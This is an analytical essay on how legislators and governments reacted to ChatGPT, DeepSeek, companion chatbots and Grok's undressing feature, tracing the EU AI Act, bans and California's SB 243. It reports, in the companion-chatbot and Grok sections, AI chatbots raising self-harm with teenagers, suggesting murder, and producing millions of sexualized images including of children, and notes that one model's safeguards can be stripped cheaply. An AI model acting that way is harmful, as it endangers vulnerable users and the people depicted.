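ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Open Future's *Open AI releases ChatGPT* (2022) describes the debate on general-purpose models as "relatively marginal" until ChatGPT's launch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Parliament had been discussing these models since at least the summer of 2022, but the launch made the discussion much more intense.

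In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the law, made the first new proposal, which was aimed almost directly at ChatGPT. They wanted to label AI as high-risk if it could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a center-right member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Voss had a point, because the label would have covered a chatbot drafting a birthday message as well as one drafting medical advice.

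Lobbyists responded quickly too. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023. March was the busiest month, with 67. About two thirds of the meetings were with companies or trade associations. OpenAI had seven meetings, which placed it among the most active lobbyists for the first time. The figures cover only meetings that members chose to register.

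Over the next two months Parliament dropped the high-risk label and shifted its focus from chatbots to the models behind them. On May 11 two committees agreed on duties for providers of "foundation models". Stanford researchers had introduced the term for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on June 14 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

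Its new Article 28b would have required providers to show the authorities how they dealt with "reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy", even if nobody had yet built the model into a product. Providers of models that generate content would also have had to make clear that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training. These extra duties reflected complaints about chatbots and image generators, but the rest of the article applied to any foundation model, popular or not.

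### The agreement of December 2023

The negotiations nearly failed over general-purpose models. According to Gstrein and colleagues, France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn. France hoped that its start-up Mistral AI would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. So ChatGPT also created opposition to the rules by giving governments a national industry to protect.

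On November 28 the Spanish presidency offered a compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model could qualify in two main ways. One was to have "high impact capabilities", which the law would presume if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. The other was to have "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the law would presume once the model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Either capability or business adoption could therefore be enough on its own.

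The final law relies more heavily on capability. It lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and makes the number of users one of several factors the Commission can weigh when it designates a model. Legislators gave capability the main role in one of the few places where they had to choose explicitly between capability and popularity.

The Council and Parliament reached agreement on December 9, 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The separate category of foundation models disappeared. According to Uuk's summary, providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The duties are lighter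 for most open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

Microsoft had asked negotiators to exempt foundation models that companies did not place on the market. The November compromise excluded research and development before release from the rules, which matters for models that companies do not release.

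### The four dates

For general-purpose language models as a group, the dates are:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The capability existed | By May 2020, with GPT-3 |
| Outsiders could learn of it | May 2020, from OpenAI's paper |
| The public could easily use it | November 30, 2022, with ChatGPT; selected developers had access from June 2020 |
| EU legislators first acted | November 29, 2021, with an exemption; May 13, 2022, with duties |

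The Council first wrote about general-purpose AI 18 months after OpenAI disclosed GPT-3 and a year and a day before ChatGPT's launch. It drafted duties for developers more than six months before the launch. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that only consumer products attract governance attention. It is better explained by early action from experts and officials, since outside specialists raised the problem and national officials then debated it in a working group that few voters had heard of. GPT-3's disclosure may have helped, but 18 months is a long delay if the Council was responding to it.

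The legislators' record looks worse when GPT-4 is considered. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, three months before the ambassadors approved the Council's text, but did not announce it until March 2023. The Council was therefore completing its rules for general-purpose AI when a model much more capable than GPT-3 already existed. Negotiators who relied on public information could not have known how capable it was.

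Parliament's turn towards foundation models may owe something to GPT-4's greater capability and a campaign by experts, as well as to ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Parliament's negotiators proposed the high-risk label and lobbying peaked. The open letter calling for a six-month pause also appeared that month, on the Future of Life Institute's website.

### Whether ChatGPT blindsided the legislators

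Critics of the AI Act often say ChatGPT took the EU by surprise and made the Act obsolete before it was finished. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" legislators in 2023, and Corporate Europe Observatory portrays officials as scrambling to keep up. Uuk replies that people had already pointed out the gap in the law and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore".

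Uuk has a stake in this argument, having worked for one of the groups that gave the warnings and helped to shape the final rules. But the Council's dated documents support the main point, since they show that three presidencies had written provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's launch. The companies also knew that such provisions were under discussion. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI told EU officials to regulate the risks of applications and not the technology, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

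Critics have a better case when they look at what legislators did with their knowledge. The Slovenian presidency exempted developers, the French presidency gave them duties with generous exceptions, and the Czech presidency postponed those duties. But in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, Parliament wrote duties into the law itself and applied them directly to models. Uuk's account of steady adaptation makes the earlier work sound more purposeful than it was.

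The two accounts are compatible if the surprise was about how many people used ChatGPT, as Gstrein and colleagues claim. Officials can know a technology exists without expecting it to gain 100 million users within two months. The launch probably changed the urgency and strength of the rules more than their subject. Without the launch, something like the Czech text would probably have become law, because every government had agreed to it. It is much less certain that the law would have included a stricter category for the most capable models.

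ChatGPT therefore fits only part of Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its launch was sudden and widely noticed, and it made possible harms easier to imagine. But policymakers and the public did not learn about general-purpose AI at the same time, because the EU's negotiators already knew about it. The launch looks more like the opening of one of John Kingdon's policy windows. Earlier drafts and consultation papers had given Parliament half-finished solutions to work from when political interest rose.

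### What changed in the way officials discussed risk

Two studies of European documents seem to disagree about how much ChatGPT changed the discussion. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used language-processing software and close reading to track changes in how EU policy documents and media articles described risk. They organized the study around the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences of risks occurring at scale.

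Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much more continuity. They studied the stories about AI in the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, including who appeared as heroes and who would benefit. According to a summary from the German research institute CAIS, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parliament kept presenting AI as promising and governable and calling for coordinated regulation, and ChatGPT's launch made little difference to this.

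Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. A legislator can keep believing that AI is useful and that the EU can govern it while changing their mind about which risks need rules. Parliament did this in 2023, when it added Article 28b but remained generally optimistic about AI. Stable narratives are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect on the law, though they do suggest that it did not frighten Parliament into a new view of AI.

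The risks that Kajava and colleagues identified also extend well beyond people's experience of chatbots. Unequal access to computing power is mainly a concern about who can build large models, and cybersecurity risks affect systems ranging from homework apps to power grids. However, because their study is tied to both ChatGPT and the AI Act, it cannot easily separate the product's effect from the legislation's.

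### Britain's turn to frontier risk

The British government reacted to the same wave of products very differently. In March 2023 it published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new AI law for the time being. By November it was hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI, such as its use in cyberattacks or biological weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of it. More than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, including some that companies had not yet released. (It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.)

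Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, explains Britain's change of approach through ideas. The release of several well-known AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread concern about existential threats to humanity. Cheung finds that Britain was responding to this perceived crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to the public interest. Cheung also treats setting the digital policy agenda as an important form of power in its own right, which implies that the people who interpret a new product for ministers can matter as much as the product.

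ChatGPT's users could see that it made up facts and wrote students' essays, but the Bletchley summit was about other dangers. Someone had to argue that a popular chatbot was a sign of far more dangerous models to come, and the British government accepted that argument. EU negotiators heard the same argument, but they already had a draft law about products on the market, so they added duties to it for the most capable models. Britain had no AI bill under negotiation and could set up a testing body within months, without first getting a parliament to agree on definitions.

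The British case is therefore good evidence that a consumer product can lead governments to examine systems the public cannot use. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT alone had this effect, because the period Cheung covers also includes GPT-4 and other releases. The open letter and similar warnings from AI researchers came in the same months and may have done more than ChatGPT to persuade ministers that the main danger lay in future models.

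## DeepSeek: the published model and the popular app

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published a model in December 2024 that came close to the best American models on some important tasks. About a month later, its chat app reached the top of the iPhone download chart. Governments began to respond only after that. That gap makes it possible to compare their responses to the model and to the app.

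### From the technical paper to the app

DeepSeek put the weights of its V3 model online on December 25, 2024, without any documentation. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the technical paper followed a day later. DeepSeek (2024) announced the model that same day, calling it its "biggest leap forward yet". V3 was open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could download and run it without DeepSeek's help. Everyone else could chat with it for free on DeepSeek's website.

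Specialists saw its importance at once. Willison concluded that a company could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared V3 with a large model from Meta. V3 looked stronger and had taken 2.8 million hours of processor time to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's model. The trade press also covered the release. SiliconANGLE published *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) the same day the paper appeared.

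On January 15, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced a free mobile app that ran on V3. Five days later the company published R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), along with a technical report. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as on par with OpenAI's o1. Appfigures estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) that people had downloaded the app more than a million times by January 24.

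Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported that the app was at the top of the iPhone chart by Monday, January 27, when technology shares fell in Asia and Europe. Shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia dropped about 17%. The same day, President Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

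| Event | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability existed | By December 2024 | By December 2024, at least in an early version |
| Outsiders could learn of it | December 25–26, 2024 | January 20, 2025, in full |
| The public could easily use it | December 26, 2024, on DeepSeek's website; January 15, 2025, in the app | January 20, 2025, on DeepSeek's website |
| Government first acted | January 27, 2025 (Trump's remark); January 28 (Italy's inquiry) | The same |

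The first date for R1 comes from the December V3 paper, which describes using R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. Careful readers could have learned from it that DeepSeek had a reasoning model it had not yet fully released.

The public reacted more strongly to DeepSeek's R1 than to its V3, though V3 may have been the larger advance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was "the real innovation" and should have made people take notice a month earlier, while R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 became popular partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not. That was an interface choice unrelated to the model's ability. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, so he had an interest in playing down R1, but he had the same interest in playing down V3.

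### The first government acts

| Date in 2025 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Italy | The privacy regulator asked DeepSeek for information, and two days later ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy |
| January 31 | Taiwan | The digital ministry told government departments not to use DeepSeek's service |
| January 31 | Texas | The governor banned the app from state devices |
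| February 4 | Australia | The Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products |
| February 4–5 | South Korea | The government urged ministries to be careful with AI services, and the industry ministry blocked DeepSeek |
| February 7 | United States | Members of Congress introduced a bill to remove the app from federal devices |

Italy's request to DeepSeek (Garante privacy, *IA*) cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people. DeepSeek replied that it had never entered the Italian market, had withdrawn its app from the local stores and did not have to follow EU data protection law. The regulator found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. Its order (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025) lists several violations, including an inadequate, English-only privacy policy and the storage of users'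 data in China. The request was made on January 28, which Fortune (2025) mistakenly gives as the date of the block.

Taiwan's government objected to DeepSeek as a Chinese product that sent data across borders, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The government could act quickly because it already had 2019 rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs cites in *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The governor of Texas added DeepSeek, two social media apps and three stock-trading apps to the state's existing list of prohibited technologies. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) describes the apps as a threat to critical infrastructure and personal information.

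Australia had used the same kind of order to restrict TikTok on government devices in 2023, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that the department's secretary found an "unacceptable level of security risk" in how much data DeepSeek collected and who might obtain it.

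South Korea's first notice also covered ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025). DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores on February 15 while it worked with the country's privacy regulator, the Associated Press reported in *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Downloads resumed on April 28 after the company changed its privacy policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

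Eighteen House members from both parties backed the U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). Josh Gottheimer, its Democratic sponsor, warned that the Chinese government could use the app for spying and disinformation. Darin LaHood, the leading Republican, also spoke of a technology race that the United States must not lose. Brown's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (2025) quotes both. According to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, the bill is still in committee.

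### What the restrictions did not cover

Most of these measures had little to do with the capabilities of DeepSeek's models. The Italian order covers the DeepSeek service, so it would not stop someone in Milan from downloading R1 and running it on their own computer. The American bill applies to "the DeepSeek application" and any later application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns.

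The Australian state of Victoria made the distinction explicit when it followed the federal order. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source language models that a public body runs on its own systems, if the whole codebase is open to inspection and suitable protections are in place. So a Victorian agency could, in principle, run a DeepSeek model itself but not use DeepSeek's own service.

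Taiwan acted on the app before it examined the model. Ten days after the ban, the digital minister said the ministry would evaluate DeepSeek's capabilities, and a national institute began to assess its security and tendency to spread misinformation (TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025)).

The technical reports had some effect. Brown reported that a January research paper on DeepSeek's capabilities "raised alarm bells" and started debates among policymakers. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would bar the import or export of any AI technology from China, which would reach well beyond the app. But the measures that took effect in those two weeks concerned the app and its users' data, and the broader argument about American competitiveness appeared mostly in speeches and proposals.

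### Other explanations for the timing

Rivalry with China clearly influenced the response. Taiwan and Texas gave DeepSeek's nationality as a reason, and neither banned ChatGPT from government devices at the same time. However, DeepSeek's nationality was the same in December, when V3 was released, as in late January, so it can explain why governments restricted this app but not when they acted. It also explains Italy's response less well, because the Italian regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

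Data protection law may be a better explanation in Italy's case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to a foreign company when it offers a service to people in the EU, and publishing a technical paper is not offering a service. A privacy regulator reading the V3 paper when it came out would have found nothing to investigate. The regulator therefore had a legal reason to focus on the product, whatever its staff thought about the model.

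The law still does not fully explain the timing of the Italian order. The order refers to a privacy policy that DeepSeek had updated on December 5, 2024 (the order gives the year as 2025, presumably by mistake). DeepSeek's web service therefore seems to have had the same weaknesses for weeks, and the regulator stepped in once the number of users rose. Its press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), notes that millions of people had downloaded the software within days.

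The fall in share prices is harder to separate from the app's success, since both made the news on January 27. The fall probably helps explain Trump's remark, which was about competition. It is a less likely reason for the bans, since those who imposed them cited data and security, not markets. Bloomberg attributes the fall to DeepSeek's claim of low training costs, but the V3 paper had given the cost figure a month earlier, so investors had also been slow to react. Amodei says the figure left out most of the company's research spending and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's normal progress.

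Timing is the biggest weakness of the case. The app's launch, R1's publication and the market's fall took place within 12 days, and Italy's inquiry began the next day. Governments could therefore have been responding to R1's technical report, which came out only eight days before the inquiry. V3 is the clearer comparison, because specialists had more than a month to discuss it before any of these governments acted. But that month included Christmas and the last weeks of the Biden administration, when officials might have been slow to respond to anything, and any classified work on V3 would not appear in the public record.

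Even with those reservations, the app's popularity best explains when the first restrictions came. Availability alone does not explain the timing, since the public had been able to use V3 on DeepSeek's website for a month, and in the app for nearly two weeks, before Italy acted.

### Chinese models without a popular app

Chinese companies later published stronger open-weight models, which spread mainly among businesses and software developers. Texas did not add Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun to its prohibited list until January 26, 2026, almost exactly a year after it added DeepSeek. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) lists 26 additions, including makers of televisions, batteries and cheap clothing, so the update is weak evidence that anyone in Texas had been following these companies' models.

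Congress gave the models much closer attention. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began a joint investigation into American companies' use of them. IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026) reports that the committees widened it to the delivery company DoorDash at the end of July. Their letter cited a public post by one of DoorDash's founders about the company's use of Chinese AI, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). The committees were therefore following up on something the company had chosen to disclose.

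The two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on November 20. It focuses on DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb's customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarized roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures would have shown little of this use (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

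The main argument against DeepSeek's app, that it could send users' data to China, hardly applied to Airbnb, which ran its models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk. They worried instead about dependence on the models, hidden behavior in them and their growing usefulness to hackers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

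Capability was also part of the concern. The report cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as a restricted American model from five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The bans of early 2025 did not address this kind of risk.

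The inquiry is good evidence against the strong version of the consumer-product claim, because none of the models at its center spread because of a popular chat app. Visible harm does not explain the inquiry well either. The report describes an attacker using a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in September and October 2026, but the committees had started work in April. Expert initiative and rivalry with China are more likely causes. Congress had set up the select committee in 2023 to examine competition with China, so its members had reason to look into Chinese technology even without a popular app.

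Consumer products still had some influence. Moolenaar had co-sponsored the 2025 bill against DeepSeek's app, and that episode may have made the later inquiry more likely. Two of the three companies the committees chose are household names, and the chairs begin their explanation of AI with the examples of pharmacy texts, travel bookings and dinner deliveries. They seem to have thought readers would care more about a model inside a familiar service than about one known only to programmers.

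The response was also slower and less forceful than in 2025. The bill against the app came 11 days after the app topped the iPhone chart, and by then several governments had issued binding restrictions. The House inquiry began 16 months after V3's release and produced recommendations seven months later.

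## Companion chatbots and tools that undress people in photographs

Governments restricted DeepSeek's app before anyone had shown that it had harmed a user. With companion chatbots and "undressing" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, the harm mostly came before the restrictions. The public had also been using both kinds of product for years before legislators made them a priority, which helps to separate the effect of a product's popularity on legislation from the effect of the harm it caused.

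### Deaths, lawsuits and hearings

Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, opened to the public in 2017. Character.AI, which lets people create characters and talk to them, followed in September 2022 and became popular with teenagers. Italy's privacy regulator was among the first authorities to respond. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. American legislators showed little interest in either app at the time.

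Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, to which he had confided suicidal thoughts. His death became widely known only in October, when his mother sued the company. In December another mother sued over her 17-year-old son, who has autism. One Character.AI chatbot had brought up self-harm with him, and another had suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules.

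Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, about seven weeks later, on January 30, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes both cases at length and quotes Padilla as saying that after Setzer's death "it became evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children."

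Federal attention came later, after a different case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Sixteen days later the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. Raine's father and Setzer's mother testified to a Senate subcommittee the following week. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, because Reuters had reported that August, based on a leaked document, that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The guidelines were internal, but the chatbots were already public.

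### What SB 243 requires

The law covers AI that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition depends on what a chatbot does for its user, not on how capable the underlying model is. It could therefore include a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as an app sold as a companion. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or a company's internal research.

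The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. A company may not offer a chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users in danger to a crisis line, and it must publish details of the protocol. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

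Padilla's original proposal was considerably stricter:

| Subject | Version of March 2025 | Law of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users who might be misled; every three hours only for known minors |
| Features that encourage heavy use | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and pressure to keep chatting | No rule |
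| Outside audits | Regular | None |
| Annual figures for the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to a crisis service, from July 2027 |

The last change removed perhaps the most useful figure, the number of times a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. A count of crisis referrals shows only how often the protocol worked as intended. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters after amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games.

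### Where the parties differ

*The State of State AI* (2025), a review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, links the chatbot laws of 2025 to court cases and to incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to consider suicide. Most of the chatbot laws of early 2026 follow SB 243 in requiring disclosure, self-harm protocols and limits on sexual content for minors.

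The main disagreement is about age verification. SB 243's duties towards minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 may get none of the protection. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age verification and to give parents oversight of their children's accounts. Age checks would make the protections harder to evade, but they would also require adults to prove their age, often by giving personal information to the company or a contractor.

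This is a difference of degree. Michigan's Democratic-led Senate passed an age-verification bill in April 2026. In California, where Democrats hold large majorities, two matching bills would require age checks, annual risk assessments and independent audits, and each had passed its first chamber by August 3, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The California bills would restore some of what SB 243 lost.

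States also differ on enforcement and scope. Engine calls Oregon's law the first chatbot law to let individuals sue, but SB 243 already did. Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other platforms. According to Engine, Tennessee's law making it a felony to train AI for emotional support also allows damages of $150,000 and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model. The law is unusual because the offense can occur during training, before any customer uses the chatbot.

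Congress has moved more slowly. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, that would require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

### Laws on fake nudes before Grok

The first undressing app appeared around 2019, and some governments responded early. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that California and Virginia passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, and that Britain made sharing them a priority offense in 2023. These laws mainly targeted the people who made or shared the images, and the tools stayed on the market.

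For years the tools spread through obscure websites and apps and became easier to use. They caused repeated scandals, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude images of girls. Some officials had begun to act against the tools themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024, and the British government announced plans to ban such tools in December 2025, shortly before the Grok affair.

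President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The best-known campaigners for the law included teenage girls from Texas and New Jersey whose classmates had made fake nudes of them. The House passed the bill 409 to 2.

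No famous AI product prompted this law. Its supporters could point to identifiable victims and a harm that almost nobody would defend, and that was enough to win a nearly unanimous vote from a Congress that has passed very little AI legislation. Like the state laws, it is limited because its duties begin only once somebody publishes an image. Platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour rule, so it did not yet apply to X when Grok's images spread there.

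### Grok at the turn of 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of Musk's social network X can give it instructions in public posts. According to Michigan Public (2026), a researcher noticed in May 2025 that it would produce sexualized images in response to requests such as "take off her clothes". That summer the separate Grok app gained a "spicy mode". Governments did not respond to either development on the scale that they did the following January.

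Requests for Grok to undress women and girls in photographs became a trend on X between December 28 and 31. According to a timeline by Futurism, the first official responses came on January 2, when French prosecutors promised to investigate and India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing. Fortune (2026) reported that the French investigation followed complaints from lawmakers. On January 5 a European Commission spokesman told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." On January 10 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to Tech Policy Press's country-by-country record.

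Later that month, The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. The two estimates are closer than they seem, because the newspaper's is deliberately conservative and covers a shorter period.

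X restricted the feature on January 14, just over two weeks after the trend began. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone Grok app could still undress people in photographs. Public pressure and threats from regulators changed the product before any new law did.

### The EU ban

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The package was meant to ease the burden on companies, mainly by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it did not ban undressing tools. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the later ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. Köver notes that undressing apps had been causing scandals for years, but that Grok probably drew the largest wave of public attention.

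The Council added a ban on March 13, 2026, and two parliamentary committees proposed one five days later (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The trend on X had begun about eleven weeks before the Council acted. On March 26, the full Parliament voted 569 to 45 for the whole package, including the ban (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators agreed on a text on May 7. Parliament approved it in June, the Council followed on June 29, and the law entered into force on July 27. Companies had until December 2 to comply.

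Legislators could move this quickly because they added the ban to an existing bill. A new proposal from the Commission would almost certainly have taken longer. In the same package, they postponed duties for AI used in hiring, education and border control until December 2027, which shows that they considered those duties less urgent. People may never learn that such a system was used to assess them, whereas X's users could see Grok's images in their feeds.

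The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems as a reason for banning them. Companies may not offer an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or one intended to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The regulation also prohibits people from deliberately using AI to make these images, but does not penalize producing one by accident.

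The rule is hard to define precisely. The recital explaining its scope is about 900 words long and covers consent, cartoons, medical images, clothing try-on apps and the editing of existing intimate pictures. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, had warned that a badly drafted ban could harm open-source developers who took proper precautions. Under the final law, what a developer must do about misuse depends partly on how it distributes the system. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version.

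The ban does not cover realistic images of partly undressed adults if their intimate parts are hidden and they are not engaged in sexually explicit activity. Many of the requests to Grok were to put women in bikinis, so the law would probably not cover a large share of the images that led people to demand it, though other laws might still apply.

Enforcement is likely to be easier against large companies than against the obscure sites where the problem began. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which matters far more to a company like xAI than to an anonymous operator abroad. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). They had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is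 too short to judge a law, and the Commission has also used a separate law about online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep people from finding these tools, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### The four dates

The table adds the date when the harm became widely known and lists Grok separately from the older undressing apps.

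| Event | Companion chatbots | Undressing apps | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability existed | By 2017 in simple form; by 2022 with modern language models | By about 2019 | By May 2025 |
| Outsiders could learn of it | 2017; 2022 | About 2019 | May 2025 |
| The public could use it | 2017 (Replika); September 2022 (Character.AI) | About 2019 | May 2025 |
| The harm became widely known | October 2024, with the Setzer lawsuit | By 2023, with the Spanish case | Late December 2025 |
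| Government first acted | February 2023 (Italy); January 30, 2025 (California's bill) | 2019–2020, against the images; August 2024, against the tools | January 2, 2026 |

California's bill came more than two years after Character.AI opened, but about three months after the first lawsuit became public. With Grok, officials took seven months to respond to the capability and less than a week to respond to its mass use. Visible harm therefore explains these dates better than availability does. Italy's action against Replika is an exception, because the regulator acted on a risk to children without waiting for a death. Some states also passed laws on sexual deepfakes long before undressing tools had a large audience.

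### Products, victims and narrow laws

Popularity still affected what governments did. The EU had not banned undressing sites despite their millions of visits, and its November 2025 proposal did not cover them. Then a well-known chatbot undressed people in photographs publicly, on a network that politicians and journalists use every day. The harm wasn't new, but it was now much harder to overlook, and regulators could easily identify the company involved.

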